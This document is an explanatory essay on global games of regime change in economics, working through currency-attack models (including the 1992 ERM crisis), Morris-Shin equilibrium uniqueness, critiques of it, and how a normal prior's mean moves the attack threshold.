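# Regime-Change Attack Games: How the Distribution of Fundamentals Shapes Coordination

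## The attack game and why it has several outcomes

Regime-change games model situations in which many people each decide whether to attack an institution, which falls only if enough of them do. Economists apply them to bank runs, debt crises and revolutions. A standard example is the currency peg, a government's promise to exchange its currency for foreign money at a fixed rate. Speculators attack a peg by borrowing the currency and selling it. If the government abandons the peg and the currency loses value, they buy it back for less, repay the loan and keep the difference. If the government keeps the peg, they lose the interest and fees.

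On 16 September 1992 speculators sold enormous quantities of British pounds. The pound belonged to the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), under which governments kept their currencies within set bands of one another, so the Bank of England had to buy pounds to keep the price within its band. According to *The Sterling Crisis*, The Independent's hour-by-hour chronology, the Bank announced a lending rate of 12 percent at 11 a.m. and 15 percent at 2:17 p.m., then ended its defense for the day at 4 p.m. Britain left the ERM after spending what dealers guessed was £10 billion, about 40 percent of its reserves. *Britain's last currency crisis*, a history based on the Bank's archives, puts the spending at $22 billion and the net loss at about $4.91 billion. The loss was smaller than the spending because the Bank still owned the pounds it had bought, which had lost only part of their value.

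Sweden had pegged its krona to the ECU, a basket of European currencies. On the same day its central bank, the Riksbank, raised its annual rate on overnight loans to banks to 500 percent, and the krona held for the moment. The Library of Congress (2022) dates the end of the Swedish peg to 19 November, by which time the Riksbank had lowered the rate in stages to 11.5 percent. France came under almost the same pressure a few days after Britain and spent similar sums, but it kept its peg and recovered its reserves, according to the Economic History Society's *A small remark with big consequences*. Speculators attacked all three pegs within days of one another, but Britain's fell at once, Sweden's fell two months later and France's survived.

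### Rules and payoffs

In the benchmark game of *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007), a continuum of agents all choose at the same time whether to attack or abstain. There are so many agents that no single one affects the outcome, and their total number is scaled to 1. The attack size, A, is the share who attack. The fundamental, θ (theta), measures the strength of the institution, and the regime falls when A is at least θ. For example, a currency peg with θ = 0.3 falls if at least 30 percent of speculators sell.

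| | Regime falls (A ≥ θ) | Regime survives (A < θ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 1 − c | −c |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

The number c, between 0 and 1, is the cost of attacking as a fraction of the prize. It appears in both columns because an attacker pays it whether or not the attack succeeds. Suppose the end of a peg would lower the currency's value by 10 percent. A speculator who borrows for one day at 500 percent a year pays about 1.4 percent of the loan, so c is about 0.14. At 100 percent a year, which was roughly the overnight rate in London on that September afternoon, one day's interest is under 0.3 percent and c is below 0.03. Even very high annual interest rates therefore do little to deter a speculator who expects the outcome to be settled within a day.

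An agent who thinks the regime will fall with probability p expects to earn p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c from attacking, so the agent should attack when p is at least c. But p is hard to determine because it depends on how many others attack, and each of them faces the same problem. The agents' attacks are strategic complements, meaning that a larger attack makes attacking more worthwhile for everybody else.

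The government is not a player in this game. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, show how to build its decision into the rules. Their government weighs the value of keeping the peg against the cost of defending it, which rises with the share of speculators who sell and falls with the health of the economy. For each state of the economy, there is then a critical share of sellers at which the government prefers to give up, and θ can represent that share.

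Chamley (2002), in *Dynamic Speculative Attacks*, makes several criticisms of models of this kind. In these models everyone moves once and simultaneously, whereas real currency traders watch and react to each other during an attack. A trader who waits too long finds the peg already gone and earns nothing, a risk that the payoffs above leave out. The cost of attacking also matters a lot in the theory, although it is tiny for positions that last a few days. These criticisms are fair for currency markets, but the one-shot game is still useful because it leaves speculators with only one problem, guessing what the others will do.

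### Three ranges of strength

When θ is common knowledge, the outcome depends on where θ lies. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the value of θ, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

- If θ is 0 or less, the regime falls even when nobody attacks, since A = 0 is already at least θ. Attacking earns 1 − c for certain and everyone does it.
- If θ is above 1, the regime survives even when everybody attacks. Attacking loses c for certain and nobody does it.
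- If θ is above 0 and no higher than 1, the regime falls if all attack and survives if none do. This is the critical range.

The critical range has exactly two equilibria, where an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent would gain by departing alone. One agent's choice does not change A, so each agent takes A as given. If A reaches θ, attacking yields 1 − c, which is more than zero, so every agent attacks and A must be 1. If A is below θ, attacking loses c, so no agent attacks and A must be 0. Both cases are consistent with the rule for the regime's fall, because 1 is at least θ and 0 is less than θ.

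Suppose θ = 0.6 and c = 0.4. If every speculator expects all the others to sell, they all sell, A is 1, the peg falls and each earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Anyone who stayed out would earn nothing. If every speculator expects the others to do nothing, nobody sells, A is 0 and the peg stands. A lone seller would lose 0.4 without bringing down the peg. If half of the speculators attack, the peg survives, and each attacker loses 0.4 and would rather have abstained. If 70 percent attack, the peg falls, and each of the remaining 30 percent misses out on 0.6.

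Speculators as a group do better when the peg falls, since they earn 0.6 each rather than zero. Chamley compares the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can bring down a stag together but not alone. Despite their common interest, a speculator who doubts that the others will attack has good reason to hold back, and if all of them have this doubt, nobody attacks and the peg survives.

The argument does not depend on the values 0.6 and 0.4. The same two equilibria exist at θ = 0.05 and at θ = 0.95, and at any c between 0 and 1. Whether toppling a peg takes 5 percent of the speculators or 95 percent, the game predicts only that it may fall or may not. This makes the game awkward to use for policy advice. Some economists have proposed making currency trades more expensive to discourage attacks. In the game with common knowledge, raising c from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers attackers' payoffs but leaves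 the set of equilibria unchanged. Morris and Shin make the same complaint about self-fulfilling beliefs in general. The effect of such a measure depends on how the beliefs are determined, and the theory leaves that out.

### Where the model came from

The models of currency crises that followed Paul Krugman's 1979 work have only one outcome. In them, a government makes its exchange rate unsustainable, typically by letting domestic credit grow without limit. Speculators with perfect foresight attack at some point before the exchange rate would have collapsed anyway.

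Obstfeld (1984), in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises*, modeled an economy in which the central bank keeps credit steady and the fixed exchange rate could last forever. If people expect that policy to continue even after a run, no run can happen, because the currency would rise once the bank stopped intervening and anyone who had joined the run would lose money. Obstfeld then assumed instead that the public believes a run would push the central bank into inflationary credit growth. Under that belief, the currency can fall after a run, so joining the run pays. Whether a run happens depends on a random event unrelated to the economy, and there is a continuum of equilibria, one for each sufficiently small probability that people attach to a run.

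The version that shaped the attack game came a decade later. In Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, the weak point is the government's own discomfort, for instance over high unemployment. A set of lecture notes by Angeletos (2013), *Crises and Multiple Equilibria*, reduces the mechanism to a few lines. People form an expectation e of how far the currency will drop, and only then does the government decide. If they expect a drop that never comes, output suffers. The government dislikes low output, dislikes movements in the exchange rate, and pays a fixed penalty v for breaking its promise. Keeping the peg costs it (k + ae)², where k is the gap between the output it wants and normal output, and a is the strength of the effect of surprises on output. Abandoning the peg lets it choose the depreciation that suits it best, which shrinks that loss to the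 fraction b/(a² + b), where b is its dislike of exchange-rate movements, but it must then pay v. So the government abandons the peg when

v ≤ (k + ae)² · a²/(a² + b).

When a, b and k all equal 1 and people expect no depreciation (e = 0), the government abandons its peg only if v is at most 0.5. If people expect it to abandon the peg, they foresee a depreciation of 1, which is also what it then chooses, and with e = 1 it abandons the peg for any v up to 2. A government with v = 1 therefore keeps its peg if people expect it to and drops it if they don't, because expecting a collapse makes the peg harder to keep. The peg falls whatever people expect when v is below 0.5, and survives whatever they expect when v is above 2. These are the same three ranges as before, with v measuring strength on a different scale.

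Morris and Shin credit the three ranges to Obstfeld and call a currency in the middle one "ripe for attack". By most accounts, they report, the ERM had been ripe for at least two years before its crisis and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before it collapsed in the 1990s. At any moment in those periods, a concerted sale would have forced the authorities to give up. A theory with two equilibria can explain the timing of the attacks only by adding something from outside, such as Obstfeld's lottery or an unexplained change of mood. It also can't show whether the franc was stronger than the pound or the two were equally strong and speculators settled on different equilibria.

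The same game also describes bank runs and revolts. In a bank run, depositors attack by withdrawing their money early, and θ is the share of depositors whose withdrawals would force the bank to suspend payments. In a revolt, citizens attack by joining the uprising, and θ is the share of the population whose participation would bring down the government.

### What agents know about the fundamental

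Common knowledge of θ is a much stronger assumption than every speculator knowing θ. All speculators might know that a peg is sound while some are unsure whether the others know it. That uncertainty can affect whether they attack, because each speculator's best choice depends on what the others do. A more realistic model has to specify who knows what.

The prior is the shared distribution of θ before any news arrives. It describes which strengths are common and which are rare, as a speculator might judge from the record of similar pegs. A private signal is an agent's own observation of θ, with its own error, such as one trading desk's estimate of how much a central bank is willing to spend. A public signal is an observation that all agents see and know the others see, such as an official figure for reserves, and it acts like a revision of the prior. Precision measures how tightly a distribution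 clusters and equals one divided by the variance. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 have a precision of 4, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 have a precision of 100. In the standard model, which Angeletos and colleagues also use, the prior is a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean z and precision α, and private signals have precision β.

When θ is common knowledge, the prior doesn't affect the game, because payoffs depend only on θ and A. The prior matters when agents see only noisy private signals, because they must use it to judge both the strength of the regime and what other agents are likely to have seen. Morris and Shin proved that, in their model, a small amount of private noise is enough to leave a single outcome at each θ.

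Two currency pegs have the same strength, θ = 0.6, and are equally costly to attack. One comes from a group of countries whose pegs mostly have strengths near 0.9, and the other from a group where 0.3 is usual. Speculators know which group each peg comes from, but their individual readings of θ are slightly inaccurate. A speculator who reads 0.6 in the strong group has reason to think the reading is too low and most others have seen something higher. In the weak group, the same reading is probably too high. Does the distribution that θ comes from affect which peg falls, even though the two are equally strong?

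## How private information picks out one threshold

Private noise alone can select one equilibrium in a coordination game, even when agents know nothing in advance about which strengths are common. This result goes back to *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993). It covers what they called global games, in which two players with two actions each observe random payoffs with a small error. As the error shrinks toward zero, repeatedly ruling out dominated choices leaves a single equilibrium, the one Harsanyi and Selten had named risk dominant.

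### Two investors

*Global Games*, a survey by Morris and Shin (2000), gives an example in which two players each decide whether to invest. Investing earns r if the other player also invests and r − 1 if not, and staying out earns 0. If r is above 1, investing is better whatever the other player does, and if r is below 0, staying out is always better. If r is between 0 and 1, both players investing and both staying out are equilibria.

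An action is risk dominant if it is the best choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to take either action. Investing then earns r − ½ on average, so it is risk dominant when r is above ½. If r is 0.3, two players who invest together earn 0.3 each, but a lone investor loses 0.7, so investing at equal odds loses 0.2 on average. Staying out is therefore risk dominant, although both players would be better off if both invested.

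Now suppose that neither player sees r exactly. Each gets a signal equal to r plus a normally distributed error, and before the signals arrive every value of r is equally likely. A player with signal x expects r to be x, and thinks the other player's signal is as likely to be above x as below it. If the other player invests only after a signal above some cutoff k, a player with signal k thinks the other will invest with probability ½, and expects to earn k − ½ from investing. That player must be indifferent for both to use the cutoff k, so k must be ½. Both players therefore take the risk-dominant action at every signal. This holds however small the error is, but with no error there are two equilibria again.

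The players miss joint gains whenever r lies between 0 and ½. The survey considers players who can tell each other their signals before choosing. If a player who stays out does not benefit from the other's investment, honest reports are an equilibrium and the players invest whenever doing so benefits them jointly. But if each gains even slightly from the other's investment regardless of their own choice, each wants to persuade the other to invest, and honest reports are no longer an equilibrium.

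### The currency-attack theorem

Morris and Shin extended the argument to a large crowd of speculators in their 1998 paper on currency attacks. The state of the economy is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each speculator sees a signal that is equally likely to fall anywhere within a small distance ε of the true state, then decides whether to sell the currency. The government gives up once the share of sellers reaches a known critical level, a, which rises with the state of the economy. Morris and Shin can therefore leave the government out and solve a game among speculators alone, which they call the reduced-form game. A successful seller earns the drop in the currency minus a transaction cost t. The drop shrinks as the economy gets stronger, and in the strongest states it is smaller than t.

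They prove in Theorem 1 that there is one threshold state such that, in any equilibrium, the government abandons the peg at or below it and keeps the peg above it. The proof uses three lemmas.

- **Lemma 1.** If more speculators sell at every signal, the peg falls in at least as many states, so selling becomes no less profitable for anyone.
- **Lemma 2.** Suppose everyone sells at signals below k, and consider a speculator whose signal is exactly k. This speculator's expected profit from selling falls continuously as k rises. It is positive when k is so low that the peg is doomed and negative when k is so high that the drop can't cover the cost. It is therefore zero at exactly one value, x*.
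- **Lemma 3.** In any equilibrium, speculators sell below x* and refrain above it.

Lemma 3 rules out every equilibrium except the one with threshold x*. Take any equilibrium, and let L be the lowest signal at which some speculators refrain and H the highest at which some sell, so that L is no higher than H. Since some speculators refrain at L, selling there can't be strictly profitable. Everybody with a signal below L sells, and perhaps some others do too. If only those below L sold, the share of sellers would be no larger, so by Lemma 1 selling at L would still not be strictly profitable. By Lemma 2, L is therefore at least x*. A symmetric argument shows that H is at most x*. Since L can't exceed H, both equal x*. As the economy gets stronger, the share of sellers falls and the critical share rises, so the two cross once, and the theorem follows.

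The 1998 paper also has a formula for the threshold when the noise is very small, and that formula is wrong. Morris and Shin reasoned that a speculator at the cutoff sees a signal almost equal to the threshold and so gives equal odds to collapse and survival. Frank Heinemann found the error, and the survey has the corrected condition:

(1 − a) × drop = t,

where a and the drop take their values at the threshold. The cutoff speculator thinks the peg will fall with probability 1 − a, which is generally different from ½. The cutoff signal and the threshold do converge as the noise vanishes, but the gap between them shrinks only in proportion to the noise, so it never becomes negligible relative to the speculator's uncertainty.

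The mistake affected a policy conclusion. Because the critical share a doesn't appear in the wrong formula, Morris and Shin inferred that the amount of money speculators command matters little when they are well informed, and that capital controls would then be far less effective. In the corrected condition, more speculative money lowers a and raises the threshold, and larger reserves have the opposite effects. According to the survey, reserves protect the peg in this limit only by making speculators less willing to attack, not by defeating attacks.

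### Elimination from both ends

We can follow the elimination by hand in the attack game described earlier. Suppose the cost c is 0.4 and signals are spread evenly within 0.1 of θ. Suppose also that the prior is flat, so every strength is equally likely over a range from well below 0 to well above 1. An agent who sees x then regards every θ between x − 0.1 and x + 0.1 as equally likely, and attacks if the regime falls with probability at least 0.4.

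A regime with θ of 0 or less falls whatever anyone does. An agent with a signal of 0.02 thinks θ lies between −0.08 and 0.12, so the probability that it is 0 or less is exactly 0.4. Every agent with a lower signal attacks regardless of what the others do. These attacks bring down some regimes that would have survived without them. At θ = 0.1, signals range from 0 to 0.2 and a tenth of them are below 0.02, which is just enough attackers to bring the regime down. Agents who realize that every regime up to 0.1 will fall now attack at any signal below 0.12. This brings down regimes up to 0.18, which gives agents with slightly higher signals a reason to attack, and so on.

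The same reasoning works down from the top. No attack can topple a regime with θ above 1, so agents with signals above 1.02 abstain. Without them, regimes stronger than 0.93 survive even if everybody else attacks, so agents with signals above 0.95 abstain too.

| Round | All attack at signals below | Regimes sure to fall, up to θ = | All abstain at signals above | Regimes sure to survive, above θ = |
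| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Limit | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The two processes meet at a signal cutoff x* of 0.62 and a regime threshold θ* of 0.60. When signals fall within 0.1 of θ, each round closes a sixth of the remaining distance, and the lower bound takes 23 rounds to get within 0.01 of θ*. When signals fall within 0.01 of θ, it takes 207 rounds. More precise signals therefore require more rounds of reasoning but leave θ* unchanged. It seems unlikely that currency traders reason through 207 rounds.

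### Why every attack size looks equally likely

There is a much shorter route to the same threshold. Consider the marginal attacker, whose signal is exactly x*. The attack size A is the share of agents with lower signals. With signals spread evenly within ε of θ,

A = (x* − θ + ε) / 2ε.

The marginal attacker thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere from x* − ε to x* + ε. As θ rises across this range, A falls from 1 to 0 at a constant rate, so the marginal attacker considers every attack size equally likely. Morris and Shin call this a Laplacian belief, after Pierre-Simon Laplace's suggestion to assign equal probabilities to unknown events. With a flat prior, the belief about attack size is uniform for any continuous distribution of errors, because a signal then gives no information about how it ranks among other agents' signals.

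The regime falls if θ is at most θ*, which is the same as A being at least θ*. If every A between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability of this is 1 − θ*. The marginal attacker is indifferent when that probability equals the cost of attacking, so

1 − θ* = c, and therefore θ* = 1 − c.

With c = 0.4, regimes of strength up to 0.6 fall and stronger ones survive. The size of the noise doesn't affect this threshold, only the cutoff signal, x* = θ* + ε(1 − 2c).

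The survey turns this into a rule that a person could use: estimate the state from your signal, suppose that every attack size is equally likely, and take the best action given those beliefs. In the investment example, the rule gives the equilibrium choice at every signal. In the attack game above, it gives a cutoff of 0.60 instead of 0.62, and the difference disappears as the noise shrinks. The belief about attack size is false for agents far from the cutoff, since an agent with a very low signal should expect a large attack, but this error doesn't change which action is best for them.

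With private information, raising c from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the threshold θ* from 0.9 to 0.1, whereas under common knowledge it left the set of equilibria unchanged. The Riksbank's 500 percent rate, which made c about 0.14 for a one-day attack, puts θ* at 0.86. London's 100 percent rate puts it above 0.97. Taken literally, these thresholds imply that almost any peg in the critical range would fall to a one-day attack at those rates. The French peg survived, so either it was almost strong enough to withstand any attack, speculators faced higher costs than a day's interest, or their prior beliefs about France were far from flat.

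Outside currency markets, the formula implies that better collateral can reduce the value of a loan. In a lending model from the survey, many investors each choose between renewing a loan, which pays 1 if the borrower's project succeeds and nothing if it fails, and taking collateral worth κ immediately. The project fails if too many refuse to renew. Refusing is the attack here and costs 1 − κ, so better collateral makes refusing cheaper, which raises the threshold and makes the project more likely to fail. In the survey's numerical case, increasing the collateral from nothing to 20 percent of the amount owed reduces the value of the loan from 0.50 to about 0.22 per unit owed. With much more collateral, the value rises again. *Multiple equilibria?* (Anand and König, 2026), a guide published by Germany's central bank, recommends global games for evaluating measures such as liquidity support,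 disclosure rules and capital surcharges.

A flat prior over all strengths is unrealistic, but Morris and Shin prove that the threshold approaches the same value for any smooth prior as the private noise vanishes. A very accurate signal narrows θ to a small range, over which the prior is almost flat. So if speculators can observe a peg's strength almost perfectly, two pegs with θ = 0.6 will both fall at c = 0.3 and both survive at c = 0.5, even if one comes from a strong group and the other from a weak one.

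### Almost knowing

The game has two equilibria when there is no noise, but only one when there is a tiny amount. This is because, when the noise is small, everyone knows θ accurately but nothing useful about it is common knowledge.

Suppose again that θ is 0.6 and signals fall within 0.1 of it. The lowest signal is 0.5, so everyone knows that the regime can survive if nobody attacks. But an agent who sees 0.5 has to allow that θ is 0.4 and that somebody else sees 0.3. An agent who saw 0.3 would have to allow that another sees 0.1, and an agent who saw 0.1 would have to allow that another sees −0.1. An agent who saw −0.1 would be certain that the regime is doomed and would attack. Everyone knows that nobody has such a signal when θ is 0.6, but the possibility still enters at the third step of reasoning about what others think. If signals fall within 0.001 of θ, it takes 300 steps to reach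 an agent who is certain to attack. Without noise, there is no such chain, because no agent has to allow that somebody else sees a lower signal.

Morris and Shin used this idea to interpret the 1994 peso crisis, which newspapers attributed in part to rumors of political trouble in the Mexican state of Chiapas. In their reading, such news could set off an attack even if no investor thought it said anything about Mexico's finances, because investors would no longer be sure how others saw the situation. They also suggested that the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package worked more through its publicity than its size, by restoring common knowledge that the peso was sustainable. They tested neither claim, and the second fits poorly with their own theory. Under full common knowledge, a peg in the critical range again has two equilibria, so a public rescue makes survival possible but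 doesn't guarantee it.

### Uniqueness without signals

These models assume that speculators' errors are bell-shaped or evenly spread, but nobody has observed those errors, so it is useful to know how much the argument depends on the assumption. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, restate the argument in terms of beliefs. They show that agents have a unique rationalizable action, meaning one that survives repeated elimination of dominated actions, whenever they have approximate common certainty of rank beliefs. A rank belief is the probability an agent assigns to another agent having a lower signal. It is ½ for everyone under a flat prior, but under another prior an agent with an unusual signal may have good reason to think it is higher or lower.

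In the investment game with a crowd of players, investing earns r plus the share of others who invest, minus 1. Suppose it is common certainty that every agent expects half the others to be more optimistic about r. If some agents can still justify staying out after all the eliminations, consider the most optimistic of them, who expects a return of R. Anyone more optimistic than this agent invests, so the agent expects at least half the crowd to invest. Investing therefore earns this agent at least R − ½, and staying out is only reasonable if R is at most ½. Hence everyone who expects a return above ½ invests, and by the same argument everyone who expects less than ½ stays out. The argument doesn't use a prior or noisy signals.

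Morris, Shin and Yildiz could prove this only for a finite number of players, because nobody had a suitable model of what infinitely many players believe about one another's beliefs. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, built one and extended the result to a continuum. In their version, agents need not put their own rank at exactly ½. If they put it within 0.05 of ½, and expect at least 95 percent of the population to do likewise and to expect the same of the rest, and so on, then everyone who expects a return above 0.6 or below 0.4 has only one reasonable action. The theorem doesn't settle what agents do between 0.4 and 0.6. It also doesn't cover regime change as it stands, because it requires payoffs to vary smoothly with the share who act, while an attacker's payoff jumps when the regime falls. In a game with a jump, an agent's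 decision depends on the whole distribution of attack sizes, which an average rank of ½ doesn't determine.

The attack game has only two actions, which helps private information pick out one threshold. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that only one outcome remains as noise vanishes, for any number of players and actions, but which one can depend on fine details of the noise. Golden (2026), in *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, studies two-player games in which uniqueness can fail because players who keep improving their responses to each other's last move can end up in a cycle. In games with strategic complements, such cycles require at least three actions per player. Both problems would be more likely in a model where traders choose how much to sell instead of whether to sell.

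### Other perturbations, other outcomes

The most serious objection comes from Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. They agree that multiple equilibria are fragile, but they prove that for any rationalizable action in the original game, some small change in agents' beliefs makes it the only rationalizable one. The usual vanishing noise selects the risk-dominant outcome, but a different small departure from common knowledge can select the opposite one.

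Their illustration builds on economist Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game. If r is 0.4 in the two-investor game, investing is worthwhile only if the other player invests with probability at least 0.6. In the first version, r is either −0.4 or 0.4, with equal odds. Player 1 sees r, and if it is 0.4, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2. The computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one is lost, which happens to each message with probability ½.

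1. If r is −0.4, player 1 stays out.
2. Player 2, having received nothing, thinks with probability ⅔ that r is −0.4 and so stays out.
3. Player 1, having seen r = 0.4 but received no confirmation, thinks with probability ⅔ that player 2 received nothing. The chance that player 2 invests is at most ⅓, so player 1 stays out.
4. The same calculation applies after any number of messages, and nobody ever invests.

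Suppose the −0.4 is replaced with 1.2. Player 1 invests on seeing 1.2, since investing is then better whatever player 2 does. Player 2, having received nothing, thinks this has happened with probability ⅔ and invests. Player 1, having seen 0.4 and received no confirmation, expects player 2 to invest with probability at least ⅔, which is more than 0.6, and so invests too. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so both players invest after any number of messages. After a hundred messages, the players in both versions know that r is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on through many layers. Yet they invest only in the second version, where investing is the risk-dominated choice. Balbus and colleagues find similar behavior among a crowd of players on a circle, where a signal passes from player to player until it dies out. If the players the signal never reaches choose the safe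 target, so does everyone else, however often the signal has passed them.

Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, notes that the theorem assumes every action is dominant, meaning best whatever others do, in some possible state. In an auction, this means allowing for the possibility that bidders don't know the rules. The objection doesn't apply to regime change, where each action is dominant in some states outside the critical range. Penta also shows that much weaker assumptions often lead to the same conclusion.

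A better defense of global games relies on how likely the alternative scenarios are. In the story where everyone invests, r was 1.2 half of the time before any messages went out. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris count two games as close only if they are also close in advance, so that r is 0.4 with probability near 1 from the start. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that no game that is close in this sense selects investing, and some select staying out, the risk-dominant action. But they respond that in many real situations, there was no earlier stage at which everyone agreed on the odds. People just have beliefs, and a researcher can observe at most the first few layers of them.

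Assuming a common prior with private errors seems more reasonable in some cases than others. It fits speculators deciding whether to attack a currency reasonably well, because they can look at the history of similar pegs and many of them estimate the same quantity independently. It is less convincing for a revolt with no precedent. Morris and Yildiz (2019), who assume independent individual errors in *Crises*, write that they have no theoretical foundation for doing so and call their motivation pragmatic.

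Another example from Weinstein and Yildiz, adapted from Morris and Shin, stays within the usual global-game setup. The prior on r is normal, and its variance shrinks more slowly than the private noise, so the private signals become far more accurate than the prior. Each player still has only one rationalizable action, but the cutoff depends on the prior mean. For any r between 0 and 1, everyone invests if the mean is high enough and stays out if it is low enough.

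## How the prior's mean and spread move the threshold

The prior also matters in the attack game whenever private signals contain noticeable errors. Take again two pegs of strength 0.6, one from a group whose strengths center on 0.3 and the other from a group centered on 0.9. Suppose that attacking costs c = 0.5, that strengths within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that errors in speculators' signals have a standard deviation of 0.25. The peg in the weak group falls because about 67 percent of speculators attack it, while the peg in the strong group survives because only about 2 percent do.

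### Solving the normal model

These figures come from the standard model, with a normal prior (mean z, precision α = 4) and normal signal errors (precision β = 16). All players know z, α, β and c. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, use the same two normal distributions to study coups.

The signal cutoff x* and the regime threshold θ* each depend on the other, so solving the model takes two equations.

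Write Φ(t) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is below t. At strength θ, the share of agents with signals below x* is Φ(√β(x* − θ)), which is the attack size A. It shrinks as θ rises, so it equals θ at exactly one point, the regime threshold. This gives the critical-mass condition:

θ* = Φ(√β(x* − θ*)).

The other equation describes the marginal attacker. After seeing a signal x, an agent believes that θ is normal with precision α + β and with a mean that averages the signal and the prior mean, weighted by their precisions: (βx + αz)/(α + β). In the example, the signal gets four fifths of the weight. The marginal attacker thinks the regime will fall with probability exactly c:

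Φ(√(α + β)·[θ* − (βx* + αz)/(α + β)]) = c.

Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. Applying it to both sides and rearranging gives the gap between the cutoff signal and the threshold:

x* − θ* = (α/β)(θ* − z) − (√(α + β)/β)·Φ⁻¹(c).

Putting this gap into the critical-mass condition eliminates x*:

**θ* = Φ( (α/√β)(θ* − z) − √(1 + α/β)·Φ⁻¹(c) ).**

The right-hand side is the share of agents who attack a regime that is exactly at the threshold. Since θ* appears on both sides, the equation has no closed-form solution, but it is easy to solve numerically.

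The term (α/√β)(θ* − z) measures the influence of the prior mean. It is positive when the typical regime is weaker than the threshold, so more agents attack. The coefficient α/√β is the precision of the prior times the standard deviation of the signal error, or 4 × 0.25 = 1 in the example. If both precisions double, the coefficient grows by a factor of √2, so the prior gains influence even though agents give it the same weight when estimating θ.

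The other term contains the cost c. Φ⁻¹(c) is negative when c is below one half and positive when it is above, so a lower cost raises the threshold. The factor √(1 + α/β), about 1.12 here, appears because agents who know the prior are more certain about θ than they would be from their signals alone. With no prior information (α = 0), the equation reduces to the flat-prior result, θ* = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(c)) = 1 − c.

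Angeletos (2004), in *Morris-Shin and Global Games*, derives the same equation for agents who start with a flat prior and then see a public signal. There, z is the value of the public signal and α is its precision, so results about public signals also apply to priors. The equation has a single solution for every z as long as β is at least α²/(2π), which is about 2.5 when α is 4.

### Weak groups and strong groups

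With c = 0.5, α = 4 and β = 16, the cost term is zero and the equation becomes θ* = Φ(θ* − z), where z is the prior mean. If z is 0.5, θ* is 0.5. If z is 0.3, θ* is 0.629, because Φ(0.629 − 0.3) = Φ(0.329) = 0.629.

| Prior mean z | Signal cutoff x* | Regime threshold θ* | Chance of collapse | Chance if θ* had stayed at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.711 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.655 |
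| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.289 | 0.371 | 0.255 | 0.345 |
| 0.9 | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.101 | 0.212 |

The chance of collapse is the probability that θ is at most θ*, which is Φ(√α(θ* − z)). It rises from 0.5 to 0.745 when the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The direct effect is that the group contains more weak regimes, which would raise the chance to 0.655 even if speculators kept the same threshold. The remaining 9 percentage points are a strategic effect, because speculators know that the group is weak and attack at higher signals. Regimes with strengths between 0.5 and 0.629 therefore collapse in the weak group but survive in the group centered on 0.5.

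Data on collapses would mix these two effects. If weak-looking countries lose their pegs more often, this may be because their pegs really are weaker, because their reputation attracts larger attacks, or both.

The strategic effect arises because the prior changes what agents believe about the regime and about each other. In the weak group, the marginal attacker has a reading of 0.711 but knows it is probably too high, and so estimates θ at 0.629. Most other speculators have then probably seen lower readings. The marginal attacker's rank belief is about 0.60, meaning this agent expects about 60 percent of the others to attack, compared with exactly 50 percent under a flat prior. In the group centered on 0.7, the marginal attacker has a reading of 0.289, suspects that it is too low, and has a rank belief of about 0.40.

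### The multiplier

A small change in the mean moves θ* by more than it would if agents only revised their estimates of θ, because they also revise their beliefs about which regimes will fall. Szkup (2020), in *Multiplier effect and comparative statics in global games of regime change*, separates these two effects. Suppose that the mean falls from 0.50 to 0.49 in the example. If agents kept their old beliefs about which regimes fall, the cutoff signal would rise by 0.0025, and the additional attackers would raise θ* by about 0.0015. But agents can foresee that slightly stronger regimes will now fall, so attacking becomes worthwhile at slightly higher signals. This raises θ* by another 0.0012, which raises the cutoff signal again. Each round adds about 77 percent as much as the previous one, and the total rise in θ* is 0.0066, or 4.3 times the first round.

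Szkup calls the 4.3 the multiplier effect and proves that it is always above 1 and is the same whichever parameter of the model changes. An economist can therefore find which of several policies moves the threshold most by comparing only their first-round effects. In this model, the multiplier is largest when the threshold is 0.5. It is 4.3 at a mean of 0.5 and about 3.4 at a mean of 0.9, where agents are fairly sure the regime will survive and have less reason to worry about what others do.

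Because the multiplier also applies to the cost, an informative prior can make taxes on currency trades more effective than the flat-prior formula suggests. Under a flat prior, raising c from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers θ* from 0.5 to 0.4. With a prior mean of 0.5 and the precisions of the example, the same increase lowers θ* to about 0.32.

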